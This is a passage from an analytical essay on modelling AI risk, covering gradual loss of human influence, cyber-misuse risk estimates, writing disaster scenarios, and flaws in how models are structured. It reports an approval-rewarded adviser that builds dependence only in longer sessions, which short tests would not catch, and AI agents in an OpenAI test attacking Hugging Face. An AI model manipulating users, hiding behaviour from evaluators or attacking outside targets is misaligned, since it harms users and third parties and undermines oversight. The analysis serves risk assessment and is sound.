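η is how strongly the adviser's messages build reliance, and δ is how quickly the person drifts back towards independence. If both stay constant, reliance settles at η/(η + δ). With η = 0.3 and δ = 0.1, that is 75%, as in the toy model. But raising δ to 0.4 only lowers reliance to about 43%, whereas the same value of c in the toy model eliminated it. This is because reliance in the toy model spreads only from existing reliance, while Oberman's adviser can create it where there was none.

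Both models support the claim that steady resistance keeps reliance below 100%, and Levins would have considered that agreement a small reason to believe it. He would not have given the same credit to the claim that strong resistance eliminates reliance, because it depends on one model's simplifications.

Oberman also finds that the adviser's behaviour can change suddenly. In his worked example, an adviser rewarded for approval only answers questions in sessions of up to 15 rounds. At 16 rounds, it earns more approval by spending some of them making the person more dependent. Someone who tested the adviser only in shorter sessions would find nothing wrong. Clearing its memory often enough removes this incentive but doesn't undo the harm already done. Oberman leaves out changes in what the person wants, which Kulveit and colleagues would consider important because they expect AI to reshape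 culture.

A modeller can also avoid assuming that AI's effect is harmful. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026) allows AI to improve people's reasoning as well as weaken it, and states the conditions for each result.

### General trends and single events

Jedlička also objects that both accounts look for general laws of social change and neglect one-off events. His example is railway gauges. The United States had more than 20 incompatible track widths before the Civil War, and one became the standard largely because the Union won. Someone who studied only the economics of railways would have had no reason to consider that victory.

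This describes Kulveit and colleagues fairly well, since they rely on incentives that apply everywhere and call the danger "global and permanent". It fits Kasirzadeh less well, because the collapse in her scenario begins with one particular attack, in a world already split into American and Chinese blocs. But all the unusual events in her scenario make matters worse. It includes no equally singular event that helps, such as a scandal that leads to a lasting ban on AI surveillance.

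Jedlička also doubts that AI will spread evenly across countries, because the European Union has stronger protections for workers and the Chinese Communist Party has tighter control over companies. Kulveit and colleagues reply that countries that held back would be at a competitive disadvantage. If some gave up the benefits of AI to keep their people in control, the strongest economies might be those where people had the least influence.

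The strength of that reply depends on the activity. A country whose army reacts more slowly than its neighbour's is in danger, and a slow exporter loses customers. A country that keeps human judges, teachers and carers may pay more for them but is unlikely to be conquered as a result. Competition could therefore push reliance towards 100% in some parts of society and leave lasting human control in others, which a single value of x can't represent.

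Jedlička's alternative also has a gap, because he lists ways in which events could branch, such as protest, regulation and conflict between countries, without estimating how likely any branch is. He says that his framework isn't a complete predictive model. He gives good reasons to think that the two accounts cover too few possible futures, but he doesn't establish that the futures they do cover are improbable.

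Jedlička concedes that events could follow the gradual path for a long time before unrest or revolution suddenly interrupted them. Both sides would therefore expect much the same thing in the early years, so a decade of steadily growing reliance on AI would not show which side is right. He adds that a government might suppress an uprising and emerge stronger, which is closer to what Kulveit and colleagues expect.

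### Reacting before the technology arrives

Jedlička proposes that people may react to advanced AI before it exists. He calls this a "social singularity", a sudden break in how society works caused by people's expectation of the technology. They might ban it, strike against it or fight over who controls it, which could affect whether it ever arrives.

Expectations can help cause an event or help prevent it. If enough customers believe that a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. A warning can instead prompt people to prevent what it describes, as when governments acted to avoid the epidemic in Report 9. Jedlička also mentions Karl Marx, whose predictions of class conflict gave a programme to political movements that then changed the societies he had analysed.

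The toy model can include this. Suppose a published forecast raises resistance from 0.1 to 0.1 + 0.2f, where f is the predicted level of reliance. A forecaster who ignored this effect would announce 75%, which would raise resistance to 0.25, and reliance would settle at 37.5%. Only a forecast of 50% would be correct.

Neither account includes a reaction of this kind. The closest example Kulveit and colleagues give is the early loss of investment in human skills, which is also a response to expectations but speeds up the loss of influence. Yet they hope their readers will respond in the opposite way, since they conclude that people can still manage the danger by anticipating it. These positions are consistent as long as readers treat the warning as a conditional projection.

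### Signs of a reaction

The evidence of resistance so far is mixed. Jedlička cites surveys from 2025 and 2026 that show the public divided over AI's effect on jobs and whether to trust it. He also mentions hunger strikes, attempts to sabotage AI models by corrupting their training data, and screenwriters' bargaining and strikes for rules on AI use. He acknowledges that the protests are too small to stop AI from spreading, but he expects them to grow, partly because many of the affected workers are skilled professionals who may be better able to organise.

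These reactions would affect the toy model in different ways. An unfavourable opinion in a survey has no effect until somebody acts on it. A hunger strike that wins a short pause is an interruption, as are the training pauses by AI companies in 2026. A union contract that reserves work for people is closer to a lasting increase in c, but it covers one trade and may be hard to renew once AI can do the work well.

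Local opposition to data centres mainly slows the growth of reliance. With no resistance (c = 0), halving r from 0.4 to 0.2 would only delay the rise to 100%. If c is 0.1, halving r also lowers the final level from 75% to 50%. Developers' cancellations of American projects in early 2026 probably have a much smaller effect than halving r, since a company can often build somewhere else.

There is better evidence that some influential people are reacting to expected dangers. Anthropic delayed training its next model, and Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. This fits Jedlička's idea of acting on anticipation, but it falls far short of the social break he has in mind.

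Some reactions also make reliance grow faster. Jedlička describes a 2026 study in which children formed strong bonds within days with robots that couldn't speak, and turned to them for comfort when separated from their mothers. He expects that some people will defend AI because they are attached to it or because their jobs depend on it, while others organise against it. It is unclear from history which group would win. The English machine-breakers are his main example of resistance, but he says the direct effect of such revolts was often short-lived, so they seem more like an interruption than a lasting check.

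Polls may not give much warning of a larger revolt either. Jedlička cites the sociologist Mark Granovetter's 1978 work on thresholds in collective behaviour, which explains why. Suppose 100 workers are considering a strike against AI. One will strike alone, another will join once one person is striking, a third once two are, and so on up to the last, who needs 99. The first worker walks out, and the others follow in turn until all 100 are on strike. Now suppose the second worker needs two people to go first instead of one. A poll would find almost the same opinions as before, but only the first worker would strike.

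## Estimates of catastrophic AI harm when not all harms are known

Accounts of gradual loss of control describe a danger but not its likelihood. A regulator deciding whether a company may release an AI system, or an insurer setting a premium, needs at least a rough numerical estimate. Researchers have begun to calculate such estimates for more sudden harms, mainly cyberattacks and biological weapons, but they can only count harms that somebody has thought of.

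*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) divides risk modeling into two parts. Analysts build scenarios that trace each step from a hazard, such as an AI that can write malicious software, to a harm, such as a hospital turning patients away. They also estimate how likely each scenario is and how much damage it would do. Most public estimates only give scores on tests of dangerous skills. Touzet and colleagues argue that a score is only an input to a risk model, because the harm also depends on who uses the AI and which targets they choose.

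### Nine kinds of cyberattack

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method from the bank example to nine kinds of attack. It grades attackers from 1 (hobbyists) to 5 (the most capable states).

| Attacker grade | Target | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Organisations with money or valuable data | Deceptive emails |
| 2 | The same | Data theft and extortion with bought passwords |
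| 2 | The same | Deceptive emails and password-stealing software |
| 3 | The same | Flooding a website with traffic |
| 3 | Small companies | Ransomware |
| 3 | Large companies | Ransomware |
| 4 | Small infrastructure sites | Sabotage |
| 4 | Large infrastructure sites | Sabotage |
| 5 | Governments and defence companies | Espionage |

The pairs of small and large targets test whether AI lets the same attackers take on better-defended victims.

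For each attack, the team went through the 14 tactics in MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of what hackers do. They kept only the tactics where failure would ruin the attack, and assumed that the attacker must succeed at all of them. Where a tactic has several methods, the model combines their chances of success in one of three ways. Suppose one method of breaking in works 30% of the time and another works 20% of the time, independently. If the attacker needs both, the chance of success is 6%. If either is enough and the attacker can try both, it is 44%. If the attacker can try only one and picks at random, it is 25%.

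The team based the starting values on figures from before criminals used AI widely. To estimate how AI changes them, they used two sets of test problems, 40 hacking puzzles called Cybench and 40 real software flaws called BountyBench. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) describes this for one step, developing malicious software. Experts are told that an attacker without AI has a 25% chance of success. They then look at a puzzle, assume it is the hardest one the AI can solve, and estimate the attacker's chance with that AI's help. They repeat this for five puzzles of increasing difficulty, which links an AI's test results to the attacker's chance of success.

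Multiplying best guesses can understate the expected damage. Suppose the model's four quantities are independent, and each is equally likely to be half or double its best guess. There is a 1 in 16 chance that all four are double, which would make the damage 16 times the best guess. The average over all combinations is about 2.4 times the best guess. Murray and colleagues therefore draw values at random from the experts' ranges. They then pool the experts' results much as the COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub pooled its teams' projections, so disagreement between experts widens the final range.

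The AI systems of the time raised the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios. The damage rose significantly further if AI could reliably solve every test problem. None of the four quantities explained most of the increase across the scenarios. The team had chosen only scenarios in which they expected AI to help, so the seven increases are not a finding about cybercrime in general. The two scenarios with no increase are perhaps more surprising.

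### How far to trust the cyber estimates

Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions yet. They published the figures partly so that experts could see where they disagree. Nine experts made estimates for one scenario in two rounds, with a discussion in between. They disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities.

To produce estimates on a larger scale, the team asked language models to act as experts, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values. The language models gave probabilities close to the human experts' but often predicted much smaller increases in the quantities. *Scalable Delphi* also reports agreement on probabilities and disagreement on quantities. In its comparison, however, one language model, Claude Opus 4.1, predicted larger increases than the human experts did for the more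 capable AI systems, so there is no simple correction for the difference.

Some of the model's simplifications make its estimates too low. It counts only economic damage, and it treats a partly successful attack as a failure. But it assumes that attackers have full use of an AI's dangerous abilities, which overstates the risk from a system with effective safeguards. The estimates are therefore not a lower bound, even though the list of attacks is incomplete.

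The risk model also cannot measure improvement beyond the point where an AI solves every puzzle in the tests. GPT-4o solved 12.5% of Cybench in May 2024 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved about 60% the following year, so AIs were not far from that point when the risk model came out. Jackson and colleagues also point out that the starting values depend on what criminals could do without AI, which will become harder to observe as they adopt it.

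*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) applies the same method to cyberattacks and biological weapons, and proposes safety limits based on expected harm. Its cyber model draws on public records of incidents and on tests in which AI systems attack practice networks. The records tie the estimate to real events, but they omit kinds of attack that have not happened yet. An AI system that exceeds the limit could therefore appear to be below it, as with the flood missing from the reactor example.

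### Disasters written in advance

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a routine for identifying more possible catastrophes. It sorts catastrophes into those that have been observed, those that have been imagined but not observed, and those that nobody has imagined. An organisation would regularly write detailed stories about disasters to move events out of the third group. Underwriters, the specialists who price risks for insurers, would then estimate how likely each disaster is and what it would cost.

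Carpenter and colleagues start from a standard insurance formula for the total loss up to time t:

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

N(t) is the number of catastrophes by time t, and each Z is the loss from one of them. In the simplest version, catastrophes occur at random at a constant average rate, and the loss from each does not depend on when it occurs. If one occurs every five years on average and the average loss is $5 billion, the expected loss is $1 billion a year.

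The formula shows why an analyst cannot rely on a short record. If a kind of disaster happens once a century on average, about 90% of decades contain none, so someone who used only the last ten years would usually estimate the expected loss as zero. Carpenter and colleagues call this sort of mistake the "Lucretius problem", Nassim Taleb's term for assuming that nothing can be worse than what has already happened.

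Their own estimate adds the expected losses from imagined events to those from observed events. They compare it with the estimate of an analyst who doesn't write scenarios but notices a fraction π of the imagined risk anyway. That analyst's total is lower by

(1 − π) × yearly rate of imagined events × average loss from each

Suppose disasters happen once a century on average and cost $50 billion each, for an average loss of $500 million a year. An analyst who identifies only 20% of this risk underestimates the average loss by $400 million a year and also understates how much losses could vary.

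Insurers already do something similar for terrorism. A US government programme asks them to estimate their losses from attacks that have never happened. For 2024 it described a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over part of Atlanta, and specified the street corner, the time and the wind direction. Insurers had to estimate property damage, business interruption and claims for injured workers.

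This is a good precedent for pricing an event that has no record, but the insurers only had to estimate the attack's cost to them, not its probability. Carpenter and colleagues want both, and the probability is harder to estimate because each story is so precise. The chance of that bomb exploding on that corner at that minute is practically zero, but a government would care about the chance of any such attack in any city. Somebody therefore has to decide which group of events each story represents. If the groups overlap, adding up the estimates counts the same danger twice.

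### Why separate the writers from the underwriters

The writers' job is to imagine terrible events, and they may come to find their own stories too convincing. If they also set the probabilities, one frightening story could raise the estimate above the level at which a regulator would ban an AI system. Independent underwriters can read the same story sceptically and give it a probability close to zero.

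Carpenter and colleagues expect false alarms to be more likely in the early rounds, when each story affects the average more. If a story inflates one round's estimate by $100 billion, it adds $20 billion to an average over five rounds but only $2 billion to an average over 50.

The separation doesn't help if the underwriters are as anxious as the writers. Carpenter and colleagues argue for its benefits by assuming that underwriters make smaller errors about how often larger disasters will happen, but they offer no evidence for this. The cyber experts in Murray and colleagues' study disagreed more about the effects of AI when they had to imagine more capable AI. This suggests that estimates may become less reliable for more extreme cases, although disagreement isn't the same as error.

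### What the routine assumes and what it cannot reach

The claimed improvement follows almost directly from how Carpenter and colleagues set up the comparison. They measure the other analyst's shortfall against their own estimate rather than against the true risk. They also assume that the underwriters' errors about losses average out to zero, that nobody forgets an imagined event, and that the other analyst cannot estimate the imagined risks better than the underwriters can.

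If the underwriters consistently exaggerate, the routine can make the estimate worse. Suppose the imagined disasters cost $500 million a year on average, but the underwriters say $1.2 billion. Including their figure makes the total estimate $700 million too high, while leaving the disasters out would make it only $500 million too low. Carpenter and colleagues write that even biased speculation is better than none if it produces new scenarios, but this is true only if the bias is moderate.

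They acknowledge that catastrophes may not be independent. A new hacking technique may lead to a series of attacks, and damage to a power grid can spread to financial markets. They think the model could allow for such links and that speculation would still help. That seems plausible, because a detailed story can show how one failure causes another. But an underwriter who prices each story separately would overlook the probability of several happening together.

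Their full model also includes gradual changes in risk, but they deliberately left these out of the scenario routine. The routine would therefore omit the slow loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe, even though people have already imagined it.

The routine leaves out unimagined events and gives no estimate of their total. Carpenter and colleagues warn that people who have assessed hundreds of scenarios may underestimate how much is still missing. An AI with harmful goals might choose actions that humans had not imagined, because nobody would be watching for them. Carpenter and colleagues therefore suggest keeping some scenarios secret, although this would make it harder for outside experts to check the estimates.

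It is also hard to know when to stop writing stories. In their model, the organisation should continue as long as the next story is worth more than it costs to write and price. Part of that value comes from finding ways to prevent the disaster, which could justify the work even if the probability estimates were poor. But the value of the next story depends on a danger that nobody has thought of yet.

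### The chance that the estimate itself is wrong

The correction by Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg does give the unlisted dangers some weight, without anyone having to describe them. Suppose a model puts the yearly chance of an AI-assisted cyberattack that costs more than $100 billion at 0.1%. Reviewers think there is a 5% chance that the model has a serious flaw, such as a missing route to harm. They think the yearly chance of the attack would be 2% in that case. The overall chance is

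0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 2% = 0.195%

This is nearly twice the model's figure, and just over half of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

Such flaws do happen in careful technical work. In 1954, American weapons designers expected their Castle Bravo bomb to release about 6 megatons. It released 15 because they had wrongly treated one form of lithium in the bomb as inert. Rechecking the arithmetic would not have helped, because the calculation left out that lithium's reaction.

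The 2% is hard to choose. If the reviewers had said 20%, the overall chance would have been about 1.1%, eleven times the model's figure. Reporting the result for several values would be more honest than presenting 0.195% as a measurement.

A second model can help catch routes to harm that the first one misses. If each model has a 5% chance of missing an important route, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that both miss it is 0.25%. But *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* uses Murray and colleagues' method, so it may well share their model's omissions.

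### Kinds of incident seen only once

A record of past incidents can give a rough idea of how incomplete a list is. In 1953 I. J. Good, who later predicted an intelligence explosion, published a rule that he credited to the mathematician Alan Turing:

chance that the next event is of a new kind ≈ number of kinds seen exactly once / total number of events

If there have been 40 AI incidents and 10 kinds have occurred only once, the estimated chance that the next incident is of a new kind is 10/40, or 25%. This is because an incident picked at random from the 40 has a 25% chance of being the only one of its kind, in which case it would have been new to someone who had seen only the other 39. The method doesn't require naming the unseen kinds or guessing how many there are, but it assumes that the next incident resembles a random one from the record.

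This is useful for a field with many small incidents, but it fails in several ways:

- Conditions change. If new AI systems can do things that earlier ones couldn't, the next incident does not come from the same source as the last 40, and 25% is probably too low.
- Incidents cluster. If criminals copy one known attack 20 times, the estimate falls from 10/40 to 10/60, or about 17%, although no other danger has become less likely.
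- The answer depends on the categories. An analyst who merged the ten unique kinds into five pairs would get 0%. One who treated every incident as its own kind would get 100%.
- Records are selective. Jackson and colleagues report that incident data often lack details about the AI's role, so an analyst may not be able to tell whether a kind is new.

The rule also gives no information about severity. The next new kind of incident could be an embarrassing chatbot reply or an attack on a power grid. An analyst who counted only global AI catastrophes would have no events, and the formula would give 0/0.

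The rule might be more useful for deciding when to stop writing disaster stories. If independent teams wrote 40 stories and 10 kinds of disaster appeared only once, about a quarter of further stories should describe something new, which would be a reason to continue. If nearly every story repeated an earlier one, the writers would be running out of ideas, though disasters they hadn't imagined could still happen.

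### The same inputs in a different structure

An estimate can also be wrong because the modeller combined reasonable inputs in the wrong way. In 2021 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimated the risk of a catastrophe from power-seeking AI by multiplying the probabilities of six steps, all of which must happen. If each step has a 70% chance given the earlier ones, the risk is about 12%.

The AI researcher Nate Soares objected that this makes catastrophe look like a narrow target. One could instead assume that disaster is the default and that several things must go right to prevent it. If six things must go right and each has a 70% chance, the chance of avoiding disaster is only 12%, so the risk is 88%. Better estimates of the 70% would not settle which model structure is right.

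A modeller with a background in health economics tested a less drastic change to Carlsmith's structure, which treats the risk as a series of weighted coin flips and ignores the order of events. Order matters because researchers prevent a catastrophe if they learn to make AI safe before an uncontrolled AI causes one, and AI cannot wipe out humanity if a nuclear war or a pandemic does so first.

He therefore turned the model into a race between an AI catastrophe, a solution to AI safety and an unrelated catastrophe. In his 2022 survey, people concerned about AI risk gave median dates of 2054 to 2057 for the AI catastrophe and 2060 for the solution. About 20% of the respondents expected the solution to come first, but a model that used only the medians would always have it come too late. He kept the probability of each step at the survey average and drew dates at random from the answers thousands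 of times. The estimated risk of a catastrophe from uncontrolled AI fell from 9.8% to 6.7%.

This cut the estimate by about a third without any new evidence about AI. Modeling the race also made it possible to estimate the effect of delay. Inventing advanced AI in 2070 instead of 2024 roughly halved the estimated risk, because researchers had longer to find a solution.

The lower figure isn't necessarily more accurate. Part of the reduction comes from worlds in which something else destroys humanity first, so that part doesn't mean humanity is safer. The race also assumes that one discovery removes the danger completely, and its author admitted that some survey questions were ambiguous. He didn't claim that his model was better than Carlsmith's for every purpose. But the test shows how much a range based only on uncertain inputs can leave out.

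### A check against the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing carried out a real cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Because the agents themselves were the attackers, the event gives some idea of what the published risk models had left out.

The attack doesn't fit any of Murray and colleagues' nine scenarios, all of which involve people who decide to attack and use AI to help them. With no human attackers, the model's first quantity is zero, so the expected damage it calculates is also zero. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, published in the same month as the attack, likewise defines misuse as an AI system helping a person to cause harm. It treats the automation of AI research separately, but an AI that attacks another company during a test belongs in neither category.

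*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) comes closer to covering the attack on Hugging Face. It notes that AI agents could in theory carry out a cyberattack without any human involvement. But its cyberattack flowchart starts with a malicious person, and its flowchart for a sudden loss of control starts with a superintelligent AI and ends in human extinction. The attack on Hugging Face falls between the two. The paper acknowledges that its pathways are incomplete, and it gives no probabilities.

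Researchers had therefore described the general danger, but none of these models gave this route a probability. In that respect, the attack was more like the tsunami at Fukushima than an event nobody could have imagined. But the comparison covers only a few models, and others may have done better. The warning that "AI agents act without human involvement" is also about as broad as "operator error" was before Three Mile Island.

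Allowing for the chance that the model was flawed could have raised the estimated risk, but it would not have shown OpenAI where to look. Scenario writers might have found the route if they had treated testing AI, as well as releasing it, as a possible source of harm. Carpenter and colleagues discussed tests before release, but mainly as an imperfect way to discover dangers.

A fixed safety requirement might have worked without a list of possible harms. Touzet and colleagues found that all five industries they studied, including nuclear power and aviation, combine probability estimates with firm guarantees against unacceptable events. For example, a company could run dangerous AI tests only on computers with no outside connection. If the isolation worked, it would block many kinds of escape that nobody had described.

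Modellers can now add the missing route. Its expected yearly damage is the number of tests per year, multiplied by the chance that agents attack an outside target during a test, multiplied by the average damage per attack. For example, 1,000 tests a year, a 1 in 500 chance of an attack and $10 million of damage per attack would give $20 million a year. These figures are invented, and a single known attack would be a poor basis for real ones. Because OpenAI responded to the attack, even an accurate rate for early 2026 might not apply to later tests.
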